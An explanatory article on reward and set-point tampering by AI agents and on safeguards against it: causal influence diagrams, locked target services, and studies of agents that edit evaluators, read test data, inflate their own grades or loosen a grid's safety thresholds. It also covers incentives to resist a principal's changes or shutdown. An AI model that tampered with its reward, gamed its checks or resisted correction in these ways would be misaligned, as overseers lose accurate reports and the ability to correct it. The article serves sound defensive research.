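# Preventing an Artificial Agent from Changing Its Own Targets

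## What a target is and why an agent might lower it

An artificial agent is a program, or a machine controlled by a program, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Many agents are built to keep a measured quantity at a certain value, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature and cruise control does with a car's speed. That value is the agent's target, which control engineers call the set-point. The agent's principal is the person or organization entitled to choose and change the target. If an agent scores well whenever the quantity matches the target, it can do so by changing the quantity, as the principal intends, or by changing the target to match the quantity. AI safety researchers count changing the target as a form of *reward tampering* and have proposed various ways to prevent it.

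A household thermostat can switch a boiler on and off, but it can't use the boiler to change its own temperature setting. The problem arises with agents that can take many actions, including some that affect files, settings or people, and that discover by trial or planning which actions help them meet their targets. Such an agent is given the task of reaching a target, but it may also gain the power to change that target (set-point authority), even if nobody intended it to.

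### A reward for closing a gap

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to build an agent that learns for itself which actions are rewarded. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually discounted so that rewards count for less the later they come.

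In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. A physical process produces the observed reward, typically involving a program on a nearby computer, the sensors that feed it, and perhaps a way for the user to update it. The agent maximizes the output of that process, and whether this also accomplishes the task depends on the process staying intact.

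For agents that hold a quantity steady, a natural reward comes from neuroscience. Homeostasis is the tendency of living things to keep their internal conditions within narrow bounds, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, asked how a brain might turn it into a reward signal. They describe the body at time t as a point H_t, with one coordinate for each regulated variable (glucose, temperature and so on), and the ideal state as a point H*. The distance between the two, which they call the drive, is

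D(H_t) = ( Σ_i |h*_i − h_i,t|^n )^(1/m)

where n and m are constants that set how sharply need grows with deviation. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

With a single variable, and with n = 2 and m = 1, the drive, or deficit, is the square of the gap between the variable and its set-point. The homeostatic reward is the fall in this deficit, so it is positive when the variable moves closer to the set-point and negative when it moves away.

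Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if the agent discounts the future, the policy that collects the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations from the set-point. Without discounting, the guarantee fails, because the agent regains all the reward it lost by leaving the set-point when it later returns, however dangerous the excursion was. The proof also assumes that the set-point, H*, is a constant that the modeled animal's actions cannot change. The match between earning reward and staying healthy depends on this assumption.

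### Why bounded targets looked safer

Much of the older worry about AI concerns open-ended objectives. An agent told to make a room as warm as possible always gains reward from more heat, while one told to keep the room at 21 degrees loses reward if it overshoots. Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that bounded objectives like the second lower the stakes of optimization and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. They should arguably also lessen the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

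An agent that can gain at most 36 points has less reason to seize a power station than one whose score has no ceiling. It is less clear that a given system will respect the bound. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) put two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in charge of simple simulated quantities, some with stated targets, for 100 steps at a time. The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then, in some runs, began pushing a quantity ever upward, although this lowered their reward. Both models are well behind current ones. The environments also offered no way to gain reward by cheating, so the result is more about the models' ability to respect a bound than about the temptation to cheat, which an agent can face even if it respects the bound perfectly.

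### The heating agent

Suppose a heating agent controls a room that is at 15 degrees. The principal has set the target at 21, so the gap is 6 and the deficit is 36. The agent loses 0.5 points of effort for each degree it heats the room. If it heats the room to 21, it gains 36 points for reducing the deficit to zero and loses 3 for effort, for a total of 33.

Now suppose the agent can also write to the file that holds the target, and the reward program calculates the deficit at each step from the file's current value. If the agent changes the target from 21 to 15, the deficit falls from 36 to zero even though the room is no warmer. The program gives the agent a reward of 36, with nothing subtracted for effort.

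| Plan | Final room temperature | Final target | Fall in deficit | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat to the target | 21 | 21 | 36 | 3 | 33 |
| Lower the target to 18 and heat to 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 34.5 |
| Lower the target to 15 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

An agent that lowers the target by x degrees and heats the room the rest of the way earns 33 + 0.5x. Every degree off the target is worth half a point, and the most profitable edit is the complete one. (Strictly, the best honest plan stops a quarter of a degree short of 21 and earns 33.06, because the last bit of warmth brings in less than it costs. Nothing in the comparison turns on this.)

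The reward in this example is bounded. Summed over time without discounting, it equals the starting deficit minus the final deficit, because the intermediate terms cancel. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses this property to cap what any policy can earn. The heating agent starts with a deficit of 36, so it can earn at most 36. It cannot gain by raising the target to 100 and lowering it again, because raising it loses exactly as much reward as lowering it gains. But heating and lowering the target can each remove the whole deficit, so the choice between them depends on effort. In Metoyer's experiments, agents with a low-effort action that reset their needs mostly failed to learn a task that they otherwise learned.

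Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a more general result. (*Wireheading* is an older word for an agent manipulating its own reward.) Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, some manipulating action with an expected reward of 1 is available in every state, and honest actions have an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1. Then, in every state and for any discount factor, manipulating has a higher expected return than any honest action, by at least 1 − r. This is because manipulating forever earns the most that any policy could earn, and one honest step loses at least 1 − r that later rewards cannot recover.

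The heating agent loosely fits this pattern. The maximum score is 36, but honest work scores only 33 because it takes effort. The result concerns which plan scores highest, not whether a particular agent will find it. A weak learner may never come across the file. A more capable agent is more likely to find it, but the advantage stays at 3 points.

### Moving the target, faking the reading, gaming the goal

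The heating agent could also get unearned reward without changing its target, either by holding a lamp to the thermometer or by exploiting a target that the principal chose badly. These problems have different remedies.

*Target tampering* is illegitimate influence by the agent on its target or its reward function. Agents influence their principals all the time, so the definition depends on which influence counts as illegitimate. Everitt and colleagues count influence as illegitimate when it breaks a condition the user relies on, for example that the agent leaves the reward program's code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. If a heating agent truthfully reports a fuel shortage and the householder then settles for 18 degrees, the agent has affected its target without tampering, whereas overwriting the file would be tampering.

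Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a hypothetical case with more at stake. A coding agent maintains the software that manages an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but moves the grid closer to a catastrophic blackout. The case is relevant here because the thresholds define the limits of acceptable operation, and the agent gains by moving them without making the grid safer. A strict definition might exclude it, since the thresholds are not the agent's reward function.

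Marklund and colleagues stress that causing this harm takes skill. An idle agent would leave the grid as it was, and one acting at random would be unlikely to cause more than minor disruptions. A designer can usually patch a loophole once someone has spotted it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance. The case is an illustration, not evidence that such an agent exists, though the mechanism requires nothing unusual.

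In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the target unchanged but falsifies the reading that the reward program compares with it, as with the lamp under the thermometer. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The grid agent does something similar when it rewrites the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests.

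Africa and Ting provide a simple, real case. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade the answer. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. When its own grade set the reward, Llama's reward for one-sentence news summaries climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. When outside evaluation alone set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20.

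The incentive caused only part of the inflation. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it did not, so much of the excess was overconfidence. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so cheating did not always replace doing the work. In this set-up, a model could falsify the reading just by reporting a high number, and larger models might behave differently in either direction.

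*Gaming* means exploiting a poorly chosen target without changing either the target or the reading. Suppose the principal wants a warm flat but specifies 21 degrees in the hall, and the agent shuts the doors and heats the hall. The thermometer is right and the target is unchanged, but the bedrooms are freezing. Metoyer gives an example from a small simulated world, where an agent that earns reward for relieving a "need" to pick things up can drop a key and grab it again. Each pick-up is genuine. The flaw is in what the designer chose to reward, and locking the target would not fix it, nor would it solve the problem with the lamp.

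### Three kinds of safeguard, and a tension

The proof about manipulation assumes that the manipulating action is always available and always earns the maximum. Safeguards protect the target by making one of those assumptions false.

- **No access.** The principal keeps the target where no action of the agent can reach it. The 36-point plan disappears and heating, at 33, is the best one left.
- **No motive.** The designer chooses an objective under which the edit earns nothing. If the agent scores its plans by the 21 degrees in force now, a plan that leaves the room at 15 is worth 0, whatever the file says afterwards.
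- **Detection with a penalty.** Someone, or some program, watches the target and charges the agent for illegitimate changes. The edit is worth 3 points more than heating, so an expected penalty above 3 reverses the ranking, provided the agent takes the prospect of detection into account.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to scale indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They offer no proof of this judgement, but it leads them to look for objectives that remove the agent's motive to tamper with that process. They use causal diagrams to set out the assumptions these objectives require.

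A target sometimes has to change, because principals make mistakes, go on holiday and learn what they want. A target that nobody can change would preserve a bad choice. The design must therefore let the principal change the target and prevent the agent from doing so. The heating agent, as built so far, meets neither requirement. If the principal wants to raise the target from 21 to 24, the agent must heat the room by 9 degrees, and its total falls from 33 to 31.5. If the principal is considering lowering the target to 15, the agent would get 36 without heating the room. It has a reason to obstruct the first change and encourage the second, even if it can never write to the file itself.

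Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues named the wider problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. Their test case is a shutdown button. The abstract, printed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014), describes a search for objectives that make an agent shut down safely when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press.

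Developers of current systems ask for something close to an agent that lets its principal change its target. In the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026, Askell and Carlsmith put first the requirement that a model not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. It is harder to also have the agent protect its target from accidents, because a design that does this can also make the agent resist changes by its principal. Everitt and colleagues met this trade-off in their designs, where the better choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

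## Tracing every route from the agent's actions to its target

The heating agent can lower its target by writing to a single file. Locking the file would solve the problem if there were no other route, but most systems have several, and the designer has to find them before choosing a safeguard. One way is to work backwards from the reward. For each quantity the reward program uses, the designer asks what produces it, then what could change that, and continues until reaching something the agent cannot affect.

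### An inventory of routes

For the heating agent, this search turns up six things that the agent might change.

| What the agent might change | How it could do so |
|---|---|
| The stored value | Write 15 over 21 in the target file |
| The code that reads the value | Alter the reward program so that it opens a different file or always returns 36 |
| The update mechanism | Forge a message from the householder's phone app, or block a real one |
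| The principal's instructions or feedback | Let the room get stuffy, so that the householder asks for a lower setting |
| The sensor reading | Hold a lamp to the thermometer |
| The agent's own learned copy of the target | Gather experience that teaches it a lower target |

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues cite a real bug that illustrates the code route. In some versions of a Super Mario game, a player can run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable game-playing agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score. In their hypothetical example for the update mechanism, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own and installs a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

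It is easy to overlook the copy of the target that an agent learns in training. After training, an agent often runs with fixed parameters and no reward signal. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out, it still acts as if it were maximizing its training reward. The target it acts on is then in its parameters, so editing the target file may not change its behavior. A designer who guards only that file does not prevent the agent from influencing its target during training.

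Permission records can reveal some of the routes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) maps influence among software agents by matching what one can write with what another can read. Comparing everything the heating agent can write to with everything the reward program and the updater read will likewise reveal overlaps, such as a shared folder. The paper also treats delegation as a possible two-way channel, because the content an agent returns can influence the agent that asked for it. Suppose a household assistant has permission to edit the target and asks the heating agent for a daily summary. The heating agent then has a route to the target through the summary, even though it cannot open the file. Permission records won't reveal the lamp, so someone still has to think about the physical room.

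### Causal influence diagrams

The inventory lists what the agent might reach, but not whether it would gain anything by reaching it. Causal influence diagrams help determine that. Analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict which things a system trained to maximize an objective would benefit from influencing.

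A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. A square *decision node* is a choice the agent makes. A round *chance node* is any other variable, such as the room's temperature. A diamond-shaped *utility node* is a number the agent tries to maximize, and if there are several, it maximizes their expected sum. A solid arrow from one node into a chance or utility node means that the first may directly influence the second. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

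The diagram for one step of the heating agent has a single square, the action, with information links from the current reading and the current target. It has circles for the next room temperature, the next reading and the next target, and a diamond for the reward. If the target is writable, two chains of solid arrows matter most:

action → room temperature → reading → reward

action → target → reward

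The lamp adds a third, action → reading → reward. (The old reading and old target also have arrows into the reward, which depends on the fall in the deficit, and the action has one because effort costs points. They make no difference below.)

### The path rule

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event increases the agent's reward. On a diagram, influencing a variable X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, from a decision node to a utility node. The writable target and the reading lie on such paths, and so does the room temperature, which the principal wants the agent to influence.

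Everitt, Carey and colleagues make the idea exact for diagrams with one decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. Start from the agent's best policy, π*. Leave everything as that policy would have it, except that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. If the expected utility changes, and does so for every optimal policy, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X:

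E_π*[ U_{X_d} | pa ] ≠ E_π*[ U | pa ]

Here U is the utility, U_{X_d} is the utility after the substitution, and pa is the information that the agent has when it decides.

The heating agent's best plan is to write 15 into the file and leave the boiler off, which earns a reward of 36. If the target is replaced with 21, the value it would have had if the agent had done nothing, the room is still at 15, so the deficit has not fallen and the reward is 0. Because this replacement changes the reward, the agent has an incentive on the target.

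Suppose the designer moves the file out of the agent's reach, which removes the arrow from the action to the target. The target is then 21 whatever the agent does. The best plan is to heat the room, which earns 33 points with or without the substitution. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that, in general, a diagram with one decision is compatible with an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

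The path from action to target to reward has two arrows, and removing either one breaks it. Locking the file removes the arrow into the target, while choosing an objective that does not depend on later changes to the file removes the arrow out of it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses a proposal by Stuart Armstrong that alternates between the two kinds of cut. A question-answering system that earns reward for correct forecasts might make a forecast come true, for instance by predicting a bankruptcy that then scares off investors. Armstrong's remedy is to toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the system earns nothing for it. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system earns reward if it proves correct, so the system is never rewarded for an answer that could influence events.

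Everitt, Carey and colleagues also define the *value of control* of a variable as positive if the agent could get more utility by setting it. This requires a path from the variable to the utility, but doesn't require one from the agent's decision to the variable. With the file locked, control of the target is still worth about 3 points to the heating agent, the difference between 36 and 33, so the whole incentive returns if the lock fails. Cutting the arrow from target to reward removes both the incentive and the 3 points, at least in a single-step diagram, where no later action depends on the target.

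A path can also run through the agent's own later decisions. Suppose the agent checks a weather forecast before heating, and the forecast affects the reward in no other way. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the forecast is then to make it more informative. This matters for agents that learn their targets from people, because an agent can want better information without wanting a particular answer.

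### Why a diagram can rule out a motive but not establish one

The agent has no incentive to alter X if no path leads from its action to X, since its choice then cannot affect X. It also has no incentive if no path leads from X to the reward, since altering X then cannot change the reward. Both conclusions follow from the diagram alone, whatever the probabilities are.

The presence of a path proves much less than its absence, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. The reward program might open the target file and then ignore it because a programmer fixed the value at 21 in the code. The diagram could still include the arrow, but overwriting the file would not increase the agent's reward. The theorem guarantees only that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram produces an incentive. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams to assert that instrumental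 goals are absent, but never that they are present.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* says that the graphical rules can overestimate incentives, but suggests adapting a result by Christopher Meek to show that almost every choice of numbers produces an incentive where the diagram permits one. A path is therefore a good reason to look closely at a system. It doesn't show how strong the incentive is, because the diagram is the same whether an edit is worth 3 points or 3,000.

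The absence of an incentive does not guarantee that the target is safe either. An agent that clears disk space to store its temperature records might delete the target file even though it gains nothing by doing so, and the definition does not cover such side effects. An agent may also act on false beliefs. If it wrongly believes it can write to the file, it may spend a good deal of effort trying.

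### The route through the principal

Locking the file removes only the direct arrow. The householder feels the room, sees the fuel bill and decides whether to change the setting, which leaves a longer path:

action → room temperature → principal's decision → target → reward

Removing the arrow into the principal's decision would leave the principal unable to respond to anything the agent does. The path rule also does not distinguish good influence from bad. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that honest conduct and manipulation both reach an overseer's decision through what the overseer observes, so a diagram flags both.

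### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues built a small example in which every part of the problem is visible. An agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. At each time t the agent receives the reward

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in goal area)

The two reward parameters, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, are each either −1 or +1, and each has its own tile on the grid. The agent flips a parameter by standing on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, Θ_diamond becomes +1 and Θ_rock becomes −1, as the user intends. At the start, Θ_diamond is −1 and Θ_rock is +1, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

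Suppose the agent has one diamond and two rocks to collect. Once the objects are in place, its reward per step depends on whether and how it changed the parameters.

| Behaviour | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then collect the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and collect the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond parameter and collect everything | +1 | +1 | 3 |

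An optimal reward maximizer sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. It ends up with the diamond in the goal area, as the user wanted, along with two rocks that the user didn't want. Everitt and colleagues derive this behaviour for an ideal agent and do not report a training run. (Agents that judge plans by their present objective leave the parameter tiles alone.)

In the diagram of this grid, two paths lead from the agent's first action to the next reward, one through the positions of the objects and one through the parameters. The user benefits from the positions and hardly ever from the parameters themselves. The designer therefore wants the agent to earn its reward through the positions, but a standard agent will use whichever path yields more reward.

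### What counts as tampering

Everitt and colleagues argue that nobody can identify tampering in this grid from its rules alone. A reinforcement learning task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. In that description the parameter tiles are ordinary features of the grid, and an agent that flips a parameter and collects everything has found the best policy.

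This counts as tampering only once someone has specified which part of the world is the reward function. In the grid, that part is the pair of parameters. The designer of a diagram makes the same choice by giving the parameters their own node instead of including them in the state node.

The designer must also specify which conditions are supposed to hold while the reward function changes. In the grid, the agent is not supposed to walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted combinations of state and action, and tampering means influencing the reward function by violating a condition. The parameters' values alone don't show whether the agent has tampered, because it can change both legitimately by visiting the user, or tamper while leaving both unchanged by taking a detour around the user.

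The designer of the heating agent might declare that the file holds the target and that only the householder's app may change it. Without this declaration, an auditor who finds 18 in the file can't tell whether anything went wrong. The sensor needs a similar declaration. A robot that turns its head changes how its camera's readings relate to the world, so Everitt and colleagues count such a change as tampering only when it goes beyond an intended range. A designer might let the heating agent open a window near the thermometer but not use the lamp.

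### Missing arrows are assumptions

A proof that an agent lacks a motive depends on the arrows the designer left out of the diagram. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains that drawing an arrow only allows for a possible influence, whereas omitting one commits the modeller to the claim that one variable does not directly affect another. For the locked heating agent, the whole safety argument depends on the claim that no action changes the file except through the principal.

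Such claims can fail in ways a sensible designer would not foresee. A bug in a Super Mario game lets the player's moves change the program code, but someone drawing a diagram of the game would have had no reason to include an arrow from one to the other. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* uses this bug to show how an agent might break a designer's assumptions. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a route, so a diagram that was accurate enough for a weak agent may mislead the designer about a stronger one.

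The choice of nodes can also hide a route. If the designer draws one node for "temperature" instead of separate nodes for the room and the reading, the lamp disappears from the diagram. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes a trade-off between detail and a clear overall picture, and leaves the choice to the modeller.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues considered a related problem, in which a system that recommends posts to earn clicks might earn more by changing its users' opinions. They proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of each user's original opinions. In the new diagram, no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward, so according to the path rule, the system has no incentive to change them.

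*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed that this verdict depends on how the designers obtained the click model. If they trained it on past user data, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and so what the system learns to recommend. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, which the diagram was supposed to rule out. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had warned that the predictions must not include such effects, and suggested training the model on posts that users see one at a time. The theorem is sound, but the same diagram can describe an unsafe system as well as a safe one.

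Kenton and colleagues propose to resolve such doubts by experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions change. The experimenter changes how one variable affects another, lets the system adapt, and checks whether its policy changes. For the heating agent, a designer could disconnect the file from the reward program in a simulation and retrain the agent. If the original agent overwrote the file and the retrained one does not, the overwriting was a means to reward. Retraining is essential because a trained policy with fixed parameters would not adapt to the change. Similarly, an ordinary thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

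Checking the diagram against records from a running system takes less work. A diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent once others are known, and Bareinboim and colleagues describe how to test this against data. If the agent can reach the file only through the principal, its actions should not help predict the new target once the old target and the principal's edits are known. A remaining correlation would be evidence of an arrow missing from the diagram or an unrecorded common cause. Finding no correlation is much weaker evidence that no other route exists, because a route the agent has not yet discovered would not show up in the records.

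The path rule is quick to apply, so a designer who is unsure of the structure can repeat the analysis on several diagrams. A cautious first diagram has an arrow from the action to every item in the inventory. To remove each arrow, the designer then needs a reason that somebody else can check, such as a file permission or a sealed thermometer.

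## Giving only the principal a way to write the target

The heating agent can overwrite its target because its program has permission to write to the file. The principal can withdraw that permission, move the target elsewhere, and accept changes only from people who prove who they are. Lowering the target to 15 would still gain the agent 36 points, but none of its permitted actions would change the target.

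### Building the lock

For the heating agent, the design takes five steps.

1. The principal moves the target into a small separate program, the target service, which runs under its own user account or on its own device. The agent's account has no access to the service's files.
2. The service lets the agent read the current target. The agent needs the number to plan, and reading it doesn't change it.
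3. The service changes the target only when an instruction carries the principal's digital signature. The householder's phone produces the signature with a secret key that never reaches the agent's computer. Each instruction also has a serial number, so the agent can't save last summer's genuine instruction to set 15 degrees and send it again in January.
4. The service records every attempt to change the target, successful or not, in a log that the agent cannot alter.
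5. The reward program, and the agent's planner if it has one, fetch the target from the service each time they need it.

The last step is easy to get wrong. If the reward program copies the target into a working file when it starts, and the agent can write to that file, the agent can change the target the program uses even though the service protects the original. The write restriction has to cover the whole *reference channel*, the route by which the target reaches the part of the system that uses it.

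*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates its official rules from its working rules by design. The official rules are a company policy in plain English, and the working rules are code derived from it. An agent handles business records, and the code checks each action before it takes effect. After each round of training, a second agent proposes improvements to the system. It is instructed not to weaken the English policy but may repair the code, so a bad repair could loosen a rule in practice without changing its text. Tests on separate tasks determine which revised system is kept, but they might not catch such a repair.

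Other programs can also undermine the lock. Suppose a household assistant is allowed to change the target, and the heating agent can influence the assistant through the daily summary the agent writes. The agent could then get its target changed by an instruction with a genuine signature. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a *confused deputy*, because it uses its own authority on behalf of a program that has none. The simplest remedy is to take away the assistant's permission to change the target.

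The designer must also decide what happens when the target service stops responding. A reward program that treats a missing target as a deficit of zero would reward the agent for crashing the service. A safer program gives no reward until the service responds again.

### Where the design comes from

In a basic control loop, the controller subtracts the measured value y from the reference input r and acts on the error, e = r − y. Its output goes to the device it controls, such as a heater, and nothing connects that output to r. Engineers often put one loop inside another, which is called cascade control. In a heated building, an outer controller might compare the room's temperature with its target of 21 degrees and set the radiator water's target to 55. An inner controller then runs the burner to hold the water at 55, and neither controller can change its own target.

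Cascade control suggests which targets an agent can safely set for itself. The heating agent could choose the target water temperature, because a bad choice would leave the room too cold and lower its reward. If it could also choose the target room temperature, there would be no higher target to judge that choice against.

Two more ideas come from computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The heating agent needs to read the target but not write it. James Anderson described the *reference monitor* in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. This component checks every attempt to use a protected resource. The programs it controls must be unable to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. The target service is a reference monitor for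 a single number, so it can be very small.

*Agent libOS* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that write their own tools. An agent can create a new tool at any time, but this gives it no new authority, because the system checks permissions when a tool attempts a basic operation. A heating agent on such a system could write a tool named "set target", but the tool would fail when it tried to change the target.

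### The Oldsmar water plant

Industrial control systems have not always protected their set-points this carefully. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move and raise the set-point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately changed it back. Three days later, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that an intruder had got in through remote-access software. He said the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that other checks would probably have caught the change. A joint advisory by the FBI and other agencies also described unauthorized access, and listed poor password security and an outdated operating system as likely weaknesses.

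Later accounts cast doubt on whether there was an intruder. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, called the incident a non-event and said the operator had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the incident.

Whoever made the change, the control software accepted a value 111 times the normal one. Individual signatures would have tied the change to one person's key, though keys can be stolen. An upper limit would have blocked the value even if a legitimate operator had typed it. A target service can also set limits, for example by refusing any room temperature outside 5 to 25 degrees. But the heating agent's edit to 15 would pass, since that is a normal setting for a household on holiday, so only a check on who is requesting the change would block it.

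### Measuring what the locks stop

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested locks of this kind on agents that do machine-learning engineering. Each agent works in a folder containing a training program, an evaluation program and data, and tries to raise a model's score by proposing edits to the files. It could train a better model, but it could also cheat, either by editing the evaluation program to report a higher score or by letting the training program read the test data. Reading the test data leaves the evaluation program intact but makes its result meaningless.

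Atinafu and Cohen used three tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive. They ran each task under four sets of permissions, which they call trust regimes. In the fully writable regime, the agent could cheat in both ways. A second regime locked the evaluator, a third blocked access to the test data during training, and a fourth did both.

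With the evaluator locked, the agent could still edit the evaluation program in its folder, but the system calculated the score with a clean copy stored elsewhere. The heating agent's reward program should likewise ignore any copy of the target that the agent can edit.

Atinafu and Cohen first used a script that always attempted both kinds of cheating, in 120 episodes per regime for each of two language models. They then ran two types of unscripted agent, in a total of 240 episodes per regime and model. They asked these agents to improve the score and did not mention cheating. The results were the same for both models.

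| Regime | Scripted edits to the evaluator that worked | Scripted reads of test data that worked | Unscripted episodes with a corrupted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully writable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped one kind of cheating and had no effect on the other. The zeros under a locked evaluator are partly guaranteed, because the system replaces any score from the agent's copy with the trusted one. They show that the lock works as designed against these edits, but the agents may still have attempted them.

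The unscripted agents tried to edit the evaluator in exactly half of their episodes and never tried to read the test data. That figure pools two types of agent with equal numbers of episodes, and Atinafu and Cohen do not report them separately. The result would be the same if one type always edited the evaluator and the other never did, so the 50% may reflect a difference between two set-ups rather than a general tendency. Atinafu and Cohen also count any patch to the evaluation program as an attempt, whatever the agent's reason. When the evaluator was writable, though, reported scores were often well above the trusted ones.

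Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of unscripted episodes by about 25 to 31%. With a control agent that made no edits, both defences together added only about 2%. The detectors, which combined a fingerprint of the evaluation program, a log of file reads and a comparison of the two scores, never flagged this control agent.

Both language models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, were small and far behind current systems. The threat model excluded attacks on the operating system and hidden channels for leaking data. The file log could also miss reads made through a separate process. The experiment therefore shows that simple locks stop simple attacks, but not how well they would work against an agent that can look for flaws in them.

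### What self-modifying agents may not edit

A *harness* is the code around a language model that runs it, gives it tools and memory, and records or scores its work. Several projects in 2026 let agents rewrite their own harnesses. This gave the agents many more ways to change their targets, so the designers had to decide which parts of the harness to protect.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly revises the harness of a coding agent. In *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026), an agent can revise its own harness mid-task. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code while dealing with members of the public. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a design but does not implement it.

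| Source | What the agent can change | What the designers protect |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Prompts, tools, skills and memory in one workspace | The program that scores runs, the run records, the choice of model |
| Krentsel and colleagues | Prompts, tools, use of memory, its method of improving itself | Past records, stored credentials, the check on new versions |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Code, prompts, tools, its description of itself | The core of its constitution, the spending limit, the stop command |
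| Yang | Skills, memory, some lower-level goals | Top-level safety rules, permissions, evaluation, the audit log, shutdown |

Lin and colleagues made the scorer read-only to keep the agent from taking shortcuts such as disabling it, switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. The agent still found real improvements, raising the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds.

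Krentsel and colleagues start from control theory. In adaptive control, a separate optimizer adjusts the controller as it runs. Exo merges the two, so the agent uses the same tools to do its task and to revise itself. A component called the guardian, G, stays outside the agent's reach and decides whether a proposed version of the harness, π′, replaces the current one, π_t:

π_{t+1} = π′ if G(s_t, π′) = 1, and π_t otherwise

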